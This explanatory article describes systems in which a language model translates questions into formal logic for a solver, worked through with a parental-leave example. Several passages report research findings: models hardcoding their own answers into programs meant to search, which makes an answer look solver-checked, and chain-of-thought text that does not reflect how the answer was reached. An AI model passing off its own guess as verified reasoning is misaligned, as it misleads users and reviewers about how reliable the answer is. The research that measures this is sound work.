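# Language models as the interface to a separate reasoning system, and what the separation guarantees

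## How the design works: one question followed from start to finish

A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word, or piece of a word. Language models can answer many questions that require reasoning, but no step of this procedure guarantees that a conclusion follows from the premises in the question. Some systems therefore leave the reasoning to a second program. The language model translates the user's question into a formal language, the second program derives the result, and the language model turns the result into a sentence. *Intermediate Languages Matter* (Beiser, Penz and Musliu, 2025) calls this arrangement neurosymbolic reasoning and adds that a system can also skip the last translation and show the formal result directly.

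The language model is the interface, and the program that derives the result is the reasoning core. A solver is a reasoning core that decides logical or mathematical problems by fixed rules, as conventional software does. *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (Huang and Deng, 2026) divides the path from question to answer into three steps. First, a language model writes the question and its premises as a formula (formalization). The solver then returns a verdict on that formula (decision). Finally, a language model turns the verdict into the answer the user reads (narration). The same model can do both language steps, or two models can share them.

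Amazon's cloud computing division, AWS, sells a service with a similar design that checks a chatbot's answers against a company's written rules. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, language models first translate the question and the drafted answer into logic, and a solver then checks the translation against the rules. The documentation uses the example of parental leave, and a question about it is simple enough to follow from start to finish.

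Suppose a company's policy reads: "Employees who have worked at least 12 months and are not on probation may take parental leave." Ana, who has worked there for 14 months, asks the company's assistant whether she may take leave. A careful personnel officer would ask her only whether she is on probation before answering.

### Formalization: from the policy to a formula

A common target for the translation is first-order logic, a formal language for statements about individuals, their properties and the relations between them. In that language the rule, the fact and the question look like this:

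- Rule: ∀x ((months(x) ≥ 12 ∧ ¬probation(x)) → leave(x))
- Fact: months(ana) = 14
- Question: leave(ana)

The letter x is a variable that stands for any employee, and ∀x means "for every employee x". The word ana is a constant that names one particular employee. The function months takes an employee and returns the number of months that employee has worked. The words probation and leave are predicates, which are true or false of an employee, and leave(x) means that x may take parental leave. The sign ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", → means "if … then", and ≥ means "is at least". The full rule means that, for every employee, if that employee has worked at least 12 months and is not on probation, then that employee may take parental leave.

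The English words in the formula are only labels. A solver would return the same result if the predicate were named P instead of probation. The symbol refers to real probation only because the translator chose to use it that way.

Deployed systems write much the same thing in a plainer notation. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy best practices* contains a rule almost identical to the one for Ana:

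`(=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12) (not isOnProbation)) eligibleForParentalLeave)`

Here the arrow comes first. There is no "for every" because the variables describe only the one employee under discussion. The comment above the rule describes employees with "12+ months", but the formula requires more than 12. Someone who has worked exactly 12 months therefore fits the comment, as it would ordinarily be read, but doesn't satisfy the formula.

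### Decision: what the solver does

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver takes a list of formulas and searches for a way to make them all true together. If such a way exists, the formulas are satisfiable. The theories, such as integer arithmetic, define what symbols like ≥ and 12 mean. Z3 and cvc5 are two prominent SMT solvers. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, a beginner's tutorial by Barrett, Tinelli and colleagues (2025), lists the possible replies as "sat" if the formulas can all be true together, "unsat" if they cannot, and "unknown" if the solver fails to settle the matter.

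None of these yet gives Ana a "yes" or a "no". To test whether a conclusion follows, Barrett and colleagues add its negation to the premises. In their example, the solver receives three statements: all humans are mortal, Socrates is human, and Socrates is *not* mortal. It returns "unsat", meaning that the three can't all be true, so the premises imply that Socrates is mortal. A second query adds the conclusion itself to the premises, to test whether they rule it out. The two results together determine the verdict.

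| Premises plus "Ana may not take leave" | Premises plus "Ana may take leave" | Verdict | AWS's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| unsat | sat | follows | VALID |
| sat | unsat | is contradicted | INVALID |
| sat | sat | undetermined | SATISFIABLE |
| unsat | unsat | the premises contradict each other | IMPOSSIBLE |

For Ana, both queries are satisfiable. She has worked 14 months in both scenarios. In one, she is on probation and may not take leave, which is consistent with the premises because the rule grants leave only to people who are off probation. In the other, she is off probation and may take leave, which is also consistent. The solver can therefore derive neither "yes" nor "no", so the verdict is "undetermined".

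The system has to distinguish "undetermined" from "unknown". "Undetermined" means that the premises leave the question open, while "unknown" means that the solver stopped without an answer, perhaps because it hit a time limit or because its method does not cover every problem of that kind. Ana's rule could produce an "unknown" in practice. As Barrett and colleagues explain, cvc5 by default generally does not try to show that formulas containing "for every" are satisfiable, so it may return "unknown" where "sat" is correct. An engineer can switch on a more thorough search, or remove the "for every" by writing the rule for Ana alone. If the engineer does neither and maps "unknown" to "the policy does not settle this", the system can make false statements about the policy.

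If Ana were on probation, the solver would still return "undetermined", although most readers of the policy would answer "no". The rule gives a sufficient condition for leave, and nothing in it excludes leave on some other ground. One remedy is to add a rule that states when an employee is not eligible. AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy* gives such a rule for a similar case, with the conclusion "not eligible" for full-time employees with 12 months or less. The other remedy is to replace → with ↔, "if and only if", which makes the two conditions necessary as well as sufficient. The solver would then return "is contradicted" if Ana were on probation, but still "undetermined" if her probation status were missing.

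The right arrow depends on what the people who wrote the policy meant, and everyday English seldom marks the difference. AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results* gives the example "Employees with 1+ year of service get parental leave." It classes the claim that someone with three months of service qualifies as INVALID. That result is correct only if the sentence means that nobody else gets leave, which is not its literal meaning.

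### Narration: putting the verdict into words

A correct answer to Ana would be: "The policy and the facts you have given do not settle this. You have worked long enough. If you are not on probation, you may take parental leave. Are you on probation?"

The formal problem supports every statement in that answer. The first sentence states the verdict, and the second is true because 14 is at least 12. The conditional sentence follows from the premises, which a solver could confirm with one more query. Adding "If you are on probation, you may not" would sound just as natural, but the formula would not support it unless the rule had the two-way arrow.

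The two scenarios agree on Ana's 14 months but differ on probation, so the final question is about probation. AWS's service returns such a pair for a SATISFIABLE result, with one scenario in which the claim is true and one in which it is false. AWS advises developers in its documentation to compare the two, then complete the answer, ask the user for the missing condition, or add a caveat. The documentation's closest example to Ana's case is a policy that requires a year of service and a form, HR-101. The drafted answer cites two years of service but leaves out the form, and the result is SATISFIABLE.

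### One error at each end

Now let the translator make a mistake. It reads the policy, keeps the 12 months and drops the probation condition:

∀x (months(x) ≥ 12 → leave(x))

The solver adds "Ana may not take leave", finds the combination impossible and returns "follows". The narrator correctly words this as "Yes, you may take parental leave." Both steps are correct, but the answer is still wrong because Ana may be on probation. AWS suggests that customers let a language model rewrite long documents as if-then rules, but warns that the model can drop exceptions like this one, so a person has to compare its output with the original.

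The other error happens after the solver has finished. This time the formula is right and the verdict is "undetermined", but the narrator writes, "No, you may not take parental leave." It has treated the lack of a proof for "yes" as a "no". If Ana is off probation, the narrator has told her she can't take leave that the policy grants her.

Both wrong answers are short, fluent and confident, so Ana cannot tell from the wording which step failed. Finding the first error requires comparing the formula with the policy, and finding the second requires comparing the sentence with the verdict.

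### Soundness, completeness and certificates

A solver is sound if every conclusion it reports follows from the formulas it was given. Soundness concerns only the relation between formulas and conclusions. The solver was therefore still sound when the translator dropped the probation condition, because leave(ana) follows from the shortened rule and the 14 months.

Completeness is the converse of soundness, and means that a solver finds every conclusion that follows. For a yes-or-no procedure of the kind Huang and Deng model, soundness and completeness together mean that it returns "sat" exactly when the formula is satisfiable. No program can do this for all of first-order logic. Barrett and colleagues trace the question of whether one could to David Hilbert in 1928, and the negative answer to Alonzo Church and Alan Turing in 1936. Solver designers therefore cover restricted classes of problems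 completely and use methods that often work on the rest. Ana's problem, with the rule written out for her alone, needs only simple arithmetic and true-or-false statements, so it is well within the classes that complete methods cover.

Logicians also call a set of premises "complete" when it settles every question the language can express. The two senses are independent. A complete solver working on Ana's incomplete premises correctly returns "undetermined".

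A solver is a large program and may contain bugs. A certificate is a record that lets a much simpler program confirm the verdict without relying on the solver. For "sat", Huang and Deng give the example of a satisfying assignment, which a checker puts into the formula to test whether every part comes out true. Ana's two scenarios are certificates of this kind, and anyone can check them by hand. For "unsat", there is no scenario to show, so the certificate has to be a proof. With the shortened rule, the proof is brief: put Ana in place of x, observe that 14 is at least 12, conclude leave(ana), and note the contradiction with "Ana may not take leave". Huang and Deng define a sound checker as one that accepts a certificate only if the verdict on that formula is correct. It would accept this proof even though the shortened rule is missing a condition.

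### Proof assistants

Proof assistants are a second kind of tool that can be used in the middle of the system. The Lean community's *Lean and its Mathematical Library* defines a proof assistant as software that provides a language for defining objects, stating their properties and proving them, and that checks each proof down to its logical foundation. In Lean, one of the best-known proof assistants, a person, a language model or an automated routine writes the proof, and a small central program called the kernel checks it. The Lean language reference explains that every routine that helps build a proof produces an object that the kernel checks, so a bug in a routine cannot make a false theorem pass.

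An SMT solver establishes a claim by searching for a counterexample and showing that none exists, whereas Lean establishes it by constructing a proof (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026, *LLM2Cert*). Given the full rule, the 14 months and the added premise that Ana is not on probation, a Lean proof that she may take leave amounts to applying the rule to her. Without the added premise no proof exists, but repeated failed attempts do not show that, because attempts could also fail when a proof exists but is hard to find. *LLM2Cert* therefore labels a claim "unresolved" when the budget for attempts runs out. To establish "undetermined" in Lean, someone would have to state it as a separate theorem and prove it by constructing the two scenarios.

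The tools can also be used together. In *Lean-SMT* (2025), cvc5 finds a proof and Lean's kernel checks it, so the solver's output serves as a certificate.

### What a missing fact means

The example so far has left Ana's unstated probation status open. This follows the open-world assumption, under which a statement that the premises do not establish may be true or false. SMT solvers, Lean and first-order logic in general all work this way.

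The closed-world assumption treats any statement that the premises do not establish as false. Databases commonly use it. If a table lists every employee on probation and Ana is not in it, she is not on probation. Logic programming languages such as Prolog have a related rule, negation as failure, which treats "not P" as proven when an exhaustive search for a proof of P fails. Such a program searches for a proof that Ana is on probation, finds none, applies the leave rule and answers "yes". This is the opposite of the narrator's mistaken "no", although both answers start from the same missing fact.

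Taken literally, the closed-world assumption makes the premises about Ana contradict each other, because it treats every unproved basic statement as false. Neither probation(ana) nor leave(ana) is provable, so both would be false. Ana would then be an employee of 14 months, off probation and without leave, which the rule forbids. Prolog avoids this contradiction by settling probation first and deriving leave from the result. Other versions apply the assumption only to chosen predicates.

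Of the test sets that Beiser and colleagues use, ProntoQA follows the closed-world assumption and has two possible answers, so a random guess is right half the time. ProofWriter and FOLIO follow the open-world assumption, which adds a third answer and lowers that chance to about a third.

Whether a working assistant should treat a missing fact as false depends on where its facts come from. If a personnel database records every probation period, the assistant can conclude from the lack of an entry that Ana is not on probation. It can't conclude this from a chat message in which she mentions only her 14 months, because people leave things out. A system that uses both sources can treat probation as closed when it has checked the database and as open when it has only her message.

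## What counts as separating language from reasoning

In Ana's case the division of labour was simple. The policy and her message supplied the premises, the solver derived the verdict, and a language model translated at both ends. Researchers and companies describe many other systems in much the same words, yet in some of them the language model does most of the reasoning. Four questions about what happens when a system runs bring out the difference:

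1. Which part supplies the premises?
2. Which part draws the inferences that lead to the conclusion?
3. Which part determines the conclusion that the user reads?
4. Can the language model skip the reasoning core or overrule it?

A system separates language from reasoning if the reasoning core draws the inferences, its verdict determines the conclusion, and the language model can neither skip nor overrule the core. The premises can come from anywhere, even from the language model, but their source affects what the answer shows. If they come from the company's policy, "follows" means that the policy grants Ana leave, but if the language model wrote them from memory, it means only that leave follows from what the model wrote.

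This definition has to distinguish translating from inferring, because translation also takes some thought. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction for puzzles and scheduling problems. Choosing an encoding, restating the conditions and settling what an ambiguous condition means all count as translation. The model is solving if it assigns, tests or rules out values for the unknowns, or if it picks between two readings by working out the answer under each. In Ana's case, choosing between the one-way and the two-way arrow is therefore translation, and concluding that she qualifies is inference.

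Four common designs compare as follows:

| Design | Source of the premises | What draws the inferences | What determines the conclusion | Can the language model bypass the reasoner? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict interface | user, documents or language model | reasoning core | the verdict | no |
| Proposer with an external checker | user, documents or language model | language model; the checker tests the result | a proposal that the checker has accepted | no |
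| Optional tool call | anything in the conversation | either part | language model | yes |
| Visible reasoning in one model | the question and the model's own knowledge | language model | language model | there is no separate reasoner |

### The strict interface

Programs that turn English into formal queries are much older than language models. In the early 1970s William Woods's LUNAR system translated geologists' questions about Apollo moon rocks into database queries. Expert systems kept their if-then rules apart from the inference engine, a general program that applied them. The front ends to such systems could handle only the phrasings their programmers had planned for.

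*Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) instead uses a language model for the translation. The model writes each problem in one of four formal languages, and a matching solver derives the result. One of the solvers, Pyke, is itself an expert-system engine. A fixed rule can word the simplest results, for example by printing "true" when the solver finds that the statement follows. When the solver returns an ordering of three vehicles by age, a language model can turn it into a sentence about which is the oldest.

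In the published experiments on Logic-LM, the language model often bypassed the solver, even though the system looks like a strict interface. When a formula broke the rules of the solver's language and couldn't be run, the system used the language model's own step-by-step answer instead. With GPT-4 as the translator, the formulas ran on 79.9% of the questions in FOLIO, a set of logic problems written by experts, but on only 32.6% of those in AR-LSAT, a set of questions from the US law school admission test. About two thirds of the AR-LSAT answers therefore came from the language model alone. Pan and colleagues guarantee the reasoning only where the translation is correct, so their guarantee doesn't cover those answers.

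*LINC* (2023) pairs a language model with a prover for first-order logic. *Prove What You Can* (Canoğlu and Qara, 2026) describes LINC as taking a majority vote over several runs of the prover. The prover's soundness applies to each run, but nothing proves that the most frequent verdict comes from a correct translation.

The solver's share of the reasoning depends on what the language model has to write. *SatLM* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) divides problem solving into parsing the problem, planning the steps and executing them, and gives the language model only the parsing. One example gives x + y = 3 and x − y = 1, and asks for x − 2. The language model copies the two equations into the solver's notation, and the solver finds x = 2 and y = 1, so the answer is 0.

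Other systems of the time had the language model write an ordinary program, which an interpreter then executed. To solve the same problem that way, the model must first add the equations to get 2x = 4, and then write code that computes 4/2 − 2. The interpreter will do the arithmetic correctly, but it will not detect a mistake in how the model combined the equations. Such a system separates calculation from language but leaves the planning to the language model.

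Elemental Cognition has built a commercial version, which it calls the "LLM sandwich", with language models as the bread and a reasoning engine as the filling. One of its applications plans round-the-world air tickets for the Oneworld airline alliance, which allow up to 16 destinations and come with dozens of rules about valid routes. The engine's premises come from two sources. Developers encode the airlines' rules in advance in Cogent, a restricted form of English that is also executable code, so that an expert can read and confirm them. Travellers describe their wishes in conversation, and the system restates its interpretation and shows it graphically so that they can correct it. The company's promise that the engine will always reason correctly does not cover the language models, and both sets of premises are confirmed because those models can still make mistakes.

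In some strict interfaces, the language model supplies the facts itself. *A Comparative Study of Neurosymbolic AI Approaches to Interpretable Logical Reasoning* (Chen, 2025) presents a system for questions such as whether Leonardo da Vinci trained the painter Jackson Pollock. A language model writes down the facts it selects as relevant and translates them into logic, and a solver derives the answer. Chen notes that the output must be true if the premises and the translation are accurate. For such a question, though, the hard part is knowing when the two painters lived, and the solver has very little reasoning left to do once the model has written down the dates.

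### A proposer with an external checker

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, object to using language models only as translators for solvers. In their alternative, LLM-Modulo, the language model proposes a complete plan, and external programs called critics test it. Some critics check correctness, for example whether each action is possible when its turn comes. Others judge style and may themselves be language models. If a correctness critic rejects the plan, a controller puts the objections into a new prompt and the language model tries again. The user receives a plan only after every correctness critic has accepted it.

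Kambhampati and colleagues prefer critics to solvers mainly because critics can handle more problems. A solver works only on problems that its formal language can express, and its search may take too long. A critic only evaluates a finished plan, which is easier, and critics for different requirements can be used together. The researchers concede that when a solver does cover a problem, it can need orders of magnitude less computation.

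LLM-Modulo does not meet the definition of separation, because the language model does the search. It still offers a strong guarantee, since if the critics are sound, every plan that passes them is correct according to their model of the problem. Completeness depends on the language model, because the loop can find only plans that the language model proposes. In tests on Blocks World, a block-stacking planning problem, the loop solved 82% of the problems within 15 rounds. It solved about 10% in a version with disguised names for the objects and actions, though the few plans it returned had passed the same check. These percentages and the paper's claim that language models cannot plan are based on models that are now well out of date, but the argument about soundness holds for a proposer of any ability.

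The same approach would work for Ana. A language model could write out two scenarios, one with leave and one without, and a short program could confirm that both fit the policy. The verdict "undetermined" would then be as secure as if a solver had found it. If the model proposed only one scenario, the check would not establish a verdict, because the model might have missed the other. A proof assistant works the same way when it checks a language model's proof. A guarantee about an answer therefore requires a sound check on that answer, which a system can have without giving the reasoning to a separate module.

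A checker provides this guarantee only if it determines the final answer. In Canoğlu and Qara's own system, a language model proposes derivations and a verdict of true, false or uncertain, and a theorem prover tests each derivation separately. If the verdict is "uncertain", the prover tries to settle the question from the premises and the derivations that passed. If the verdict is "true" or "false", the system returns it unchanged, even when some of the derivations behind it failed the test. The prover changed the language model's verdict on 6.9% of the FOLIO questions and on 19.4% of the questions in ProverQA, a harder set.

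This arrangement worked well by the usual measure. Canoğlu and Qara count 326 changes for the better and 19 for the worse across four test sets. On FOLIO, their system beat one that translated the whole problem and left the verdict to the prover. But a user can't tell from the label "true" whether the prover confirmed the reasoning or the label rests only on the language model's confidence.

### Optional tool calls and visible reasoning

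Many assistants can call a solver as one of several tools. The language model writes the call, reads the result and composes the answer. But it may also answer Ana without calling the solver, send the solver only half of the policy, or write "yes" when the solver returns "undetermined". Kambhampati and colleagues similarly argue that in planning, being able to call outside services does not guarantee that the resulting actions will achieve the goal. A developer can guard against these failures by making the surrounding program call the solver on every question and print the conclusion from a fixed template. This would bring the system much closer to a strict interface without changing the language model or the solver.

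With chain-of-thought reasoning, a single language model writes out intermediate steps and then an answer. The text resembles a derivation, but nothing forces the answer to follow from it. Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, give an example from a set of school mathematics problems. John has 13 lego sets and sells some of them at $15 each. He then buys eight video games at $20 each and has $5 left. The model works out that 13 sets would bring in $195, that the games cost $160 and that John must have had $200 in total, and it then answers that he has 0 sets left. No step in the text leads to 0. (He needed $165, so he sold 11 sets and kept 2.)

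A solver's trace lists the steps that produced its result, whereas a language model's written chain of thought may not reflect how the model reached its answer, as Lyu and colleagues point out.

### When the translator has already solved the problem

Suppose that the language model reads the policy and Ana's message, concludes that she may take leave, and gives the solver a single premise:

leave(ana)

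The solver checks whether leave(ana) follows from leave(ana) and returns "follows". That verdict is sound, and the narrator reports it accurately. The modules are still separate on a diagram, but the language model has made the only nontrivial inference.

Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues (2025) found a real case of this in *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems*. They asked the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to write a program that would search for a travel plan. The model instead worked out a plan in its reasoning text and wrote a program that contained the finished plan, with no conditions and no search, so anyone reading the program would have nothing to verify.

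Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026) measured how common this is. They gave three reasoning models four kinds of problem: scheduling meetings in a calendar, planning a day of meetings around a city, logic-grid puzzles and Blocks World. Each model had to write a program and leave the solving to it. A fourth language model labelled the paragraphs of reasoning text in which a model did some of the solving itself, and its labels matched a human's on 94% of 110 sampled paragraphs. Of the 2,000 reasoning texts, 85% contained some solving, and 77% contained a complete answer.

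Most of this work was wasted, because the program usually recomputed the answer from the conditions. Of the 1,791 programs that ran, 163 (9%) took some or all of the answer from the reasoning text. The study sorts programs into four kinds and illustrates them with a puzzle in which Ann, Bob and Cy must sit in chairs 1 to 3, with Ann to the left of Bob and Cy not in chair 1.

| Kind of program | What it might look like for the puzzle | Programs | Correct when the reasoning text had the wrong answer |
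|---|---|---|---|
| Hardcoded | prints "Ann 1, Bob 2, Cy 3" and states no conditions | 47 | 0 of 19 |
| Partly fixed | states the conditions, but also fixes Ann in chair 1 because the model worked that out | 88 | 1 of 13 |
| Steered | states all the conditions, but tries the model's own seating first | 28 | 2 of 2 |
| Independent | states all the conditions and searches | 1,628 | 32% of 84 |

The last column shows that an independent program can recover from a mistake in the reasoning text, while a hardcoded one, which lacks the separation, can only repeat it. All 26 hardcoded programs passed the test for correct output when the reasoning text had the right answer, so a developer who checks only the answers can't tell them from programs that search.

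Independence did not eliminate shared errors either, since 37 of the 84 independent programs printed the same wrong answer as the reasoning text. The cause could be a shared misreading of the problem or, as Amonkar and colleagues note, borrowing too subtle for the labelling model to detect.

Of the 47 cases of hardcoding, 40 came from one model, GPT-OSS-120B, when it wrote Python for one task, planning meetings around a city. A Python program has to contain its own search procedure, while a program for the solver Z3 only states the conditions. The models did more of the solving themselves when they had to write Python than when they wrote for Z3, and the difference was largest on the meeting task. A formal language that leaves the search to the solver therefore gives the language model less reason to do the search itself.

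A version of the same problem occurs in mathematics. Most competition questions ask for an answer, such as the smallest number with a certain property, but a theorem in a proof assistant has to be a statement. The translator can state that such a number exists, or it can work out a number and put it into the theorem. *Sage* (2026) calls the second option answer leakage. When one model did the whole translation in one step, leakage occurred on more than 70% of the problems in a large competition set. Explicitly instructing the model not to solve the problem reduced this only to 63.0%. Splitting the translation into isolated stages reduced it to 2.7%.

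Instructions had a similarly limited effect in Amonkar and colleagues' experiment. Warnings in the prompt cut the share of solver-like text by about a quarter. GPT-OSS's hardcoded meeting plans fell from 40 to 0 under one wording and to 1 under another. But its partly fixed programs rose from 11 to 15 under the first wording and fell to 7 under the second. These programs now encoded the problem but still used a visiting order that the model had chosen in advance.

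Not all such borrowing is harmful. Some planning languages cannot express a numerical condition, so the translator has to work out its consequences before writing anything down. The measurements cover only solving that a model writes out. Amonkar and colleagues could not include closed models such as Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini, because their providers return at most a summary of the reasoning.

### What Faithful Chain-of-Thought guarantees

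Lyu and colleagues designed Faithful Chain-of-Thought to prevent cases like the lego answer. A language model translates the question into a program with comments in English, and a deterministic solver or interpreter runs the program to get the answer. An early version of their paper calls the framework "faithful-by-construction". They call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents how the system arrived at its answer. This differs from a faithful formalization, which is a formula that matches a reasonable reading of the text. An explanation can be faithful in their sense even if the formula misrepresents the question.

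The argument is that the user can see how the answer came about, because the answer comes from running the program and the user can see the program.

The answer results from running the program, as long as the system has no fallback like Logic-LM's. This rules out the lego case, because an interpreter cannot print a number that the program does not produce. The run contributes more on some tasks than on others. When Lyu and colleagues removed the solver and had the language model state the answer itself, accuracy dropped sharply on three of four test sets. On the fourth, which asks for a household robot's plan, accuracy rose slightly. Each action in such a plan corresponds directly to a line of the translation, so the planner had little left to compute.

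The explanation shown to the user contains both natural-language comments and code, but only the code runs. For a question about a car park, the comments break the problem into "How many cars are there in the beginning?" and "How many cars arrive?", and the code sets one variable to 3, another to 2 and adds them. If the code set the second variable to 4, the interpreter would print 7 and the comment about two arriving cars would stay the same. In the main experiments, nothing forced the comments to agree with the code. Lyu and colleagues recommend the comments to users who cannot program, although the guarantee does not cover them.

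The explanation starts only once the program exists, so the user sees only part of how the answer came about. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the translation stage as still opaque. Ye and colleagues point out that the "translation" in this method includes planning as well as parsing. The language model determines that the two numbers of cars should be added. When the question is whether an apple would sink in water, it also supplies the densities, about 0.75 grams per cubic centimetre for an apple and 1 for water. It then writes the rule that a denser object sinks, and the solver compares the two numbers.

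The guarantee also doesn't exclude hardcoding. In one problem from the paper, Rob takes two hours to shingle a house, Royce takes 40 minutes more than double that, and the task is to find Royce's time in minutes. The method's program converts two hours to 120 minutes, doubles that and adds 40. A program consisting only of the line "answer = 280" would also produce the answer deterministically, so it would be an equally faithful explanation in this sense, but it wouldn't show the user where 280 came from.

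A faithful explanation can also reveal bad reasoning. The method correctly answered that Karachi had been part of Alexander the Great's success, but one of its steps was the false claim that Pakistan includes Afghanistan and India. A reader who knows some geography can see from this step that the answer was right by luck.

### A causal test

A tester can investigate whether the formula determines the answer by changing one part and keeping the rest fixed. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) states the condition formally for small models that write a problem e₁, an intermediate step e₂ and a result e₃. The reasoning is stepwise if e₃ depends only on e₂. If e₃ depends only on e₁, the model has skipped the step, even if e₂ is correct. Checking that the three expressions agree can't distinguish the two cases, because a model can write a correct step to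 justify a result it reached another way.

In a system with a reasoning core, e₁ is the user's question, e₂ the formula and e₃ the answer. Suppose Ana writes that she has worked for 14 months and is not on probation. The solver's verdict is "follows", and the assistant says yes. The tester then changes 14 to 10 in the formula but leaves her message unchanged. The rule no longer applies to her, so the verdict becomes "undetermined", and the assistant should say that the policy does not settle the matter. If it still says yes, it took the answer from her message rather than from the solver's verdict.

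The tester can also leave the formula unchanged and replace the verdict "follows" with "is contradicted" before it reaches the narrator. The narrator's answer should then change to "no". A narrator that has access to Ana's message and the policy may still write "yes". That answer would be right about her leave, but the narrator would fail the test because it could override a correct verdict in the same way.

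In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues ran a similar test on reasoning inside a single model. They inserted mistakes into the model's chain of thought and checked whether its answer changed. *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) reports that the results varied widely and that larger models tended to be less faithful to the reasoning they had written.

Both changes to Ana's case start from an existing formula, so neither can show whether the language model had already solved the problem when it wrote that formula. If the formula is just leave(ana) and the tester replaces it with ¬leave(ana), the answer switches from yes to no, and the system passes even though the language model did the reasoning.

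To detect or prevent that, the tester has to intervene before the translation. Amonkar and colleagues did this in their 2026 study by replacing every name, time, duration and place in the scheduling problems with placeholders such as Person1 and T1, and supplying the real values only when the program ran. The language model could still describe the structure of the problem, but it had no numbers to work out the answer from. The amount of solver-like text per problem fell by 97%, and the share of reasoning texts containing any solving fell from 94% to 15%.

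Accuracy rose by 2.6 percentage points, an increase small enough to be chance. GPT-OSS improved most, from 66% to 82%, on the Python task where it had often hardcoded its plans. It solved 28 problems there that it had previously got wrong, and for 13 of them its earlier program had borrowed from the reasoning text. So on these tasks, these models could write a working formal problem without solving it first.

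The method requires a problem whose values can be separated from its structure, and Amonkar and colleagues tried it with two models on two kinds of scheduling. It would easily hide Ana's 14 months, but not her remark that she "came back from probation in the spring", because the translator needs the wording to interpret it. A company that formalizes its leave policy before anyone asks about it gets part of the same protection, since the translator cannot adjust a rule to fit an employee whose details it has not been given. A language model with access to the question still has to translate the facts in Ana's message.

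## The arguments for and against a separate reasoner

It takes deliberate effort to keep a language model from solving the problem it is translating, and to write a company's policy in logic. The arguments for making that effort rest on different kinds of evidence, including brain scans and test scores.

### The argument from the brain

Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023), in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, divide the ability to use a language into two parts. Formal linguistic competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, for example that "the dogs in my bedroom" takes "are", not "is". Functional linguistic competence is the ability to achieve things with language, which also requires reasoning, knowledge of the world and an understanding of other people. They judged that the language models of the time had nearly mastered formal competence in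 English but were patchy at functional competence.

The distinction comes from neuroscience. Brain scans show that a set of areas called the language network, usually in the left half of the brain, becomes active when people read or hear sentences. It does not respond this way when they do arithmetic, follow a logical argument or read computer code. Those tasks engage the multiple demand network instead, even when the problem is given in words. There is also evidence from brain damage. Some people with global aphasia, who have lost almost all of their language, can still play chess, do sums and reason about cause and effect. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, add formal logic to the abilities that can survive and conclude that, in adults, no form of thought that researchers have tested depends on language.

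Mahowald and colleagues draw a lesson for machines, which amounts to this argument:

1. In people, language and reasoning depend on different mechanisms.
2. A machine that is to do both well will need a similar division.
3. Therefore a language model should be joined to separate modules for reasoning.

Some researchers dispute the first premise. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, mention critics who think that the brain research relies too heavily on scanning, and others who doubt that the two kinds of competence can be separated. *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) objects that language and thought may develop together even if adults use different mechanisms for them. Watumull, in *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, replies to Fedorenko and colleagues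 that language creates thoughts and does not merely express them. These objections matter more for psychology than for engineering, because a developer can use an existing solver whether or not a child could acquire logic without language.

The second premise is weaker, because the brain is only one example of how to combine the two abilities. Mahowald and colleagues concede that a system without an explicit division could in theory behave the same way, but they recommend the division as perhaps the safest approach.

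Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because the division could arise inside one trained network. Mahowald and colleagues themselves allow for this, and call it emergent modularity, as opposed to the architectural modularity of a system that engineers assemble from parts.

Two studies have tested whether language models develop separate modules during training. Hanna and colleagues took five language models and ten tasks, half of them formal and half functional, and searched for each task's circuit, the small part of the network that can do the task when the rest is disabled. The circuits for the formal tasks overlapped little with each other, whereas they would overlap heavily if a model had one language module. They also overlapped little with the functional circuits. However, a circuit for one formal task did better on the other formal tasks than on the functional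 ones, which suggests some division of labour. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer pattern across 46 tasks. Tasks that share a brain network in people used overlapping neurons in the models, and tasks that use different brain networks used different neurons. Evelina Fedorenko co-wrote that study and both papers behind the brain argument. If the finding holds, language models develop the brain's division through training alone, without a separate solver.

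The multiple demand network is also a poor precedent for a solver. People with healthy brains make logical mistakes, so no part of the brain guarantees sound reasoning. A closer machine counterpart would be a trained reasoning core, such as an energy-based model, which scores candidate answers and looks for the best one.

Written notation is a better human precedent for a separate reasoner than the brain is. *Reliable Reasoning Beyond Natural Language* (Borazjanizadeh and Piantadosi, 2024) appeals to the brain but also argues from the history of logic. Aristotle wrote his rules of inference in prose, which is hard to follow even where it is right. John Venn's diagrams and George Boole's algebra let people handle arguments that would be very awkward to state in words. On this view, anyone who can make mistakes in reasoning benefits from a notation with fixed rules, however their brain is organized.

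### The argument from reliability

A sound solver, unlike a language model, never reports a conclusion that doesn't follow from its formulas. Having the solver do the inference should therefore reduce mistakes, provided that the language model translates problems into formulas more reliably than it solves them. Suppose a model would solve 85 of 100 problems directly but translates only 80 correctly. Adding a perfect solver then lowers the score to about 80, or slightly more if some wrong formulas happen to give the right answer.

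The missing premise often held for the models of 2023. Pan and colleagues reported that Logic-LM improved accuracy by an average of 39.2% over direct answers and 18.4% over chain-of-thought reasoning. With GPT-4 as the translator, LINC scored 26 points higher than GPT-4's chain of thought on ProofWriter, whose problems a program generates from templates. The two scored about the same on FOLIO, whose problems were written by people.

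Borazjanizadeh and Piantadosi found larger gains in 2024, on problems they had designed to be hard for language models. The problems need only basic arithmetic, but the unknown quantities depend on one another. In one, Bob is seventh in a cinema queue, with four people between him and Alex. Sam is directly in front of Bob, Frank is directly behind Alex, and two people stand between Sam and Frank. The models considered only the possibility that Alex is behind Bob, in twelfth place, but the other clues put Alex second.

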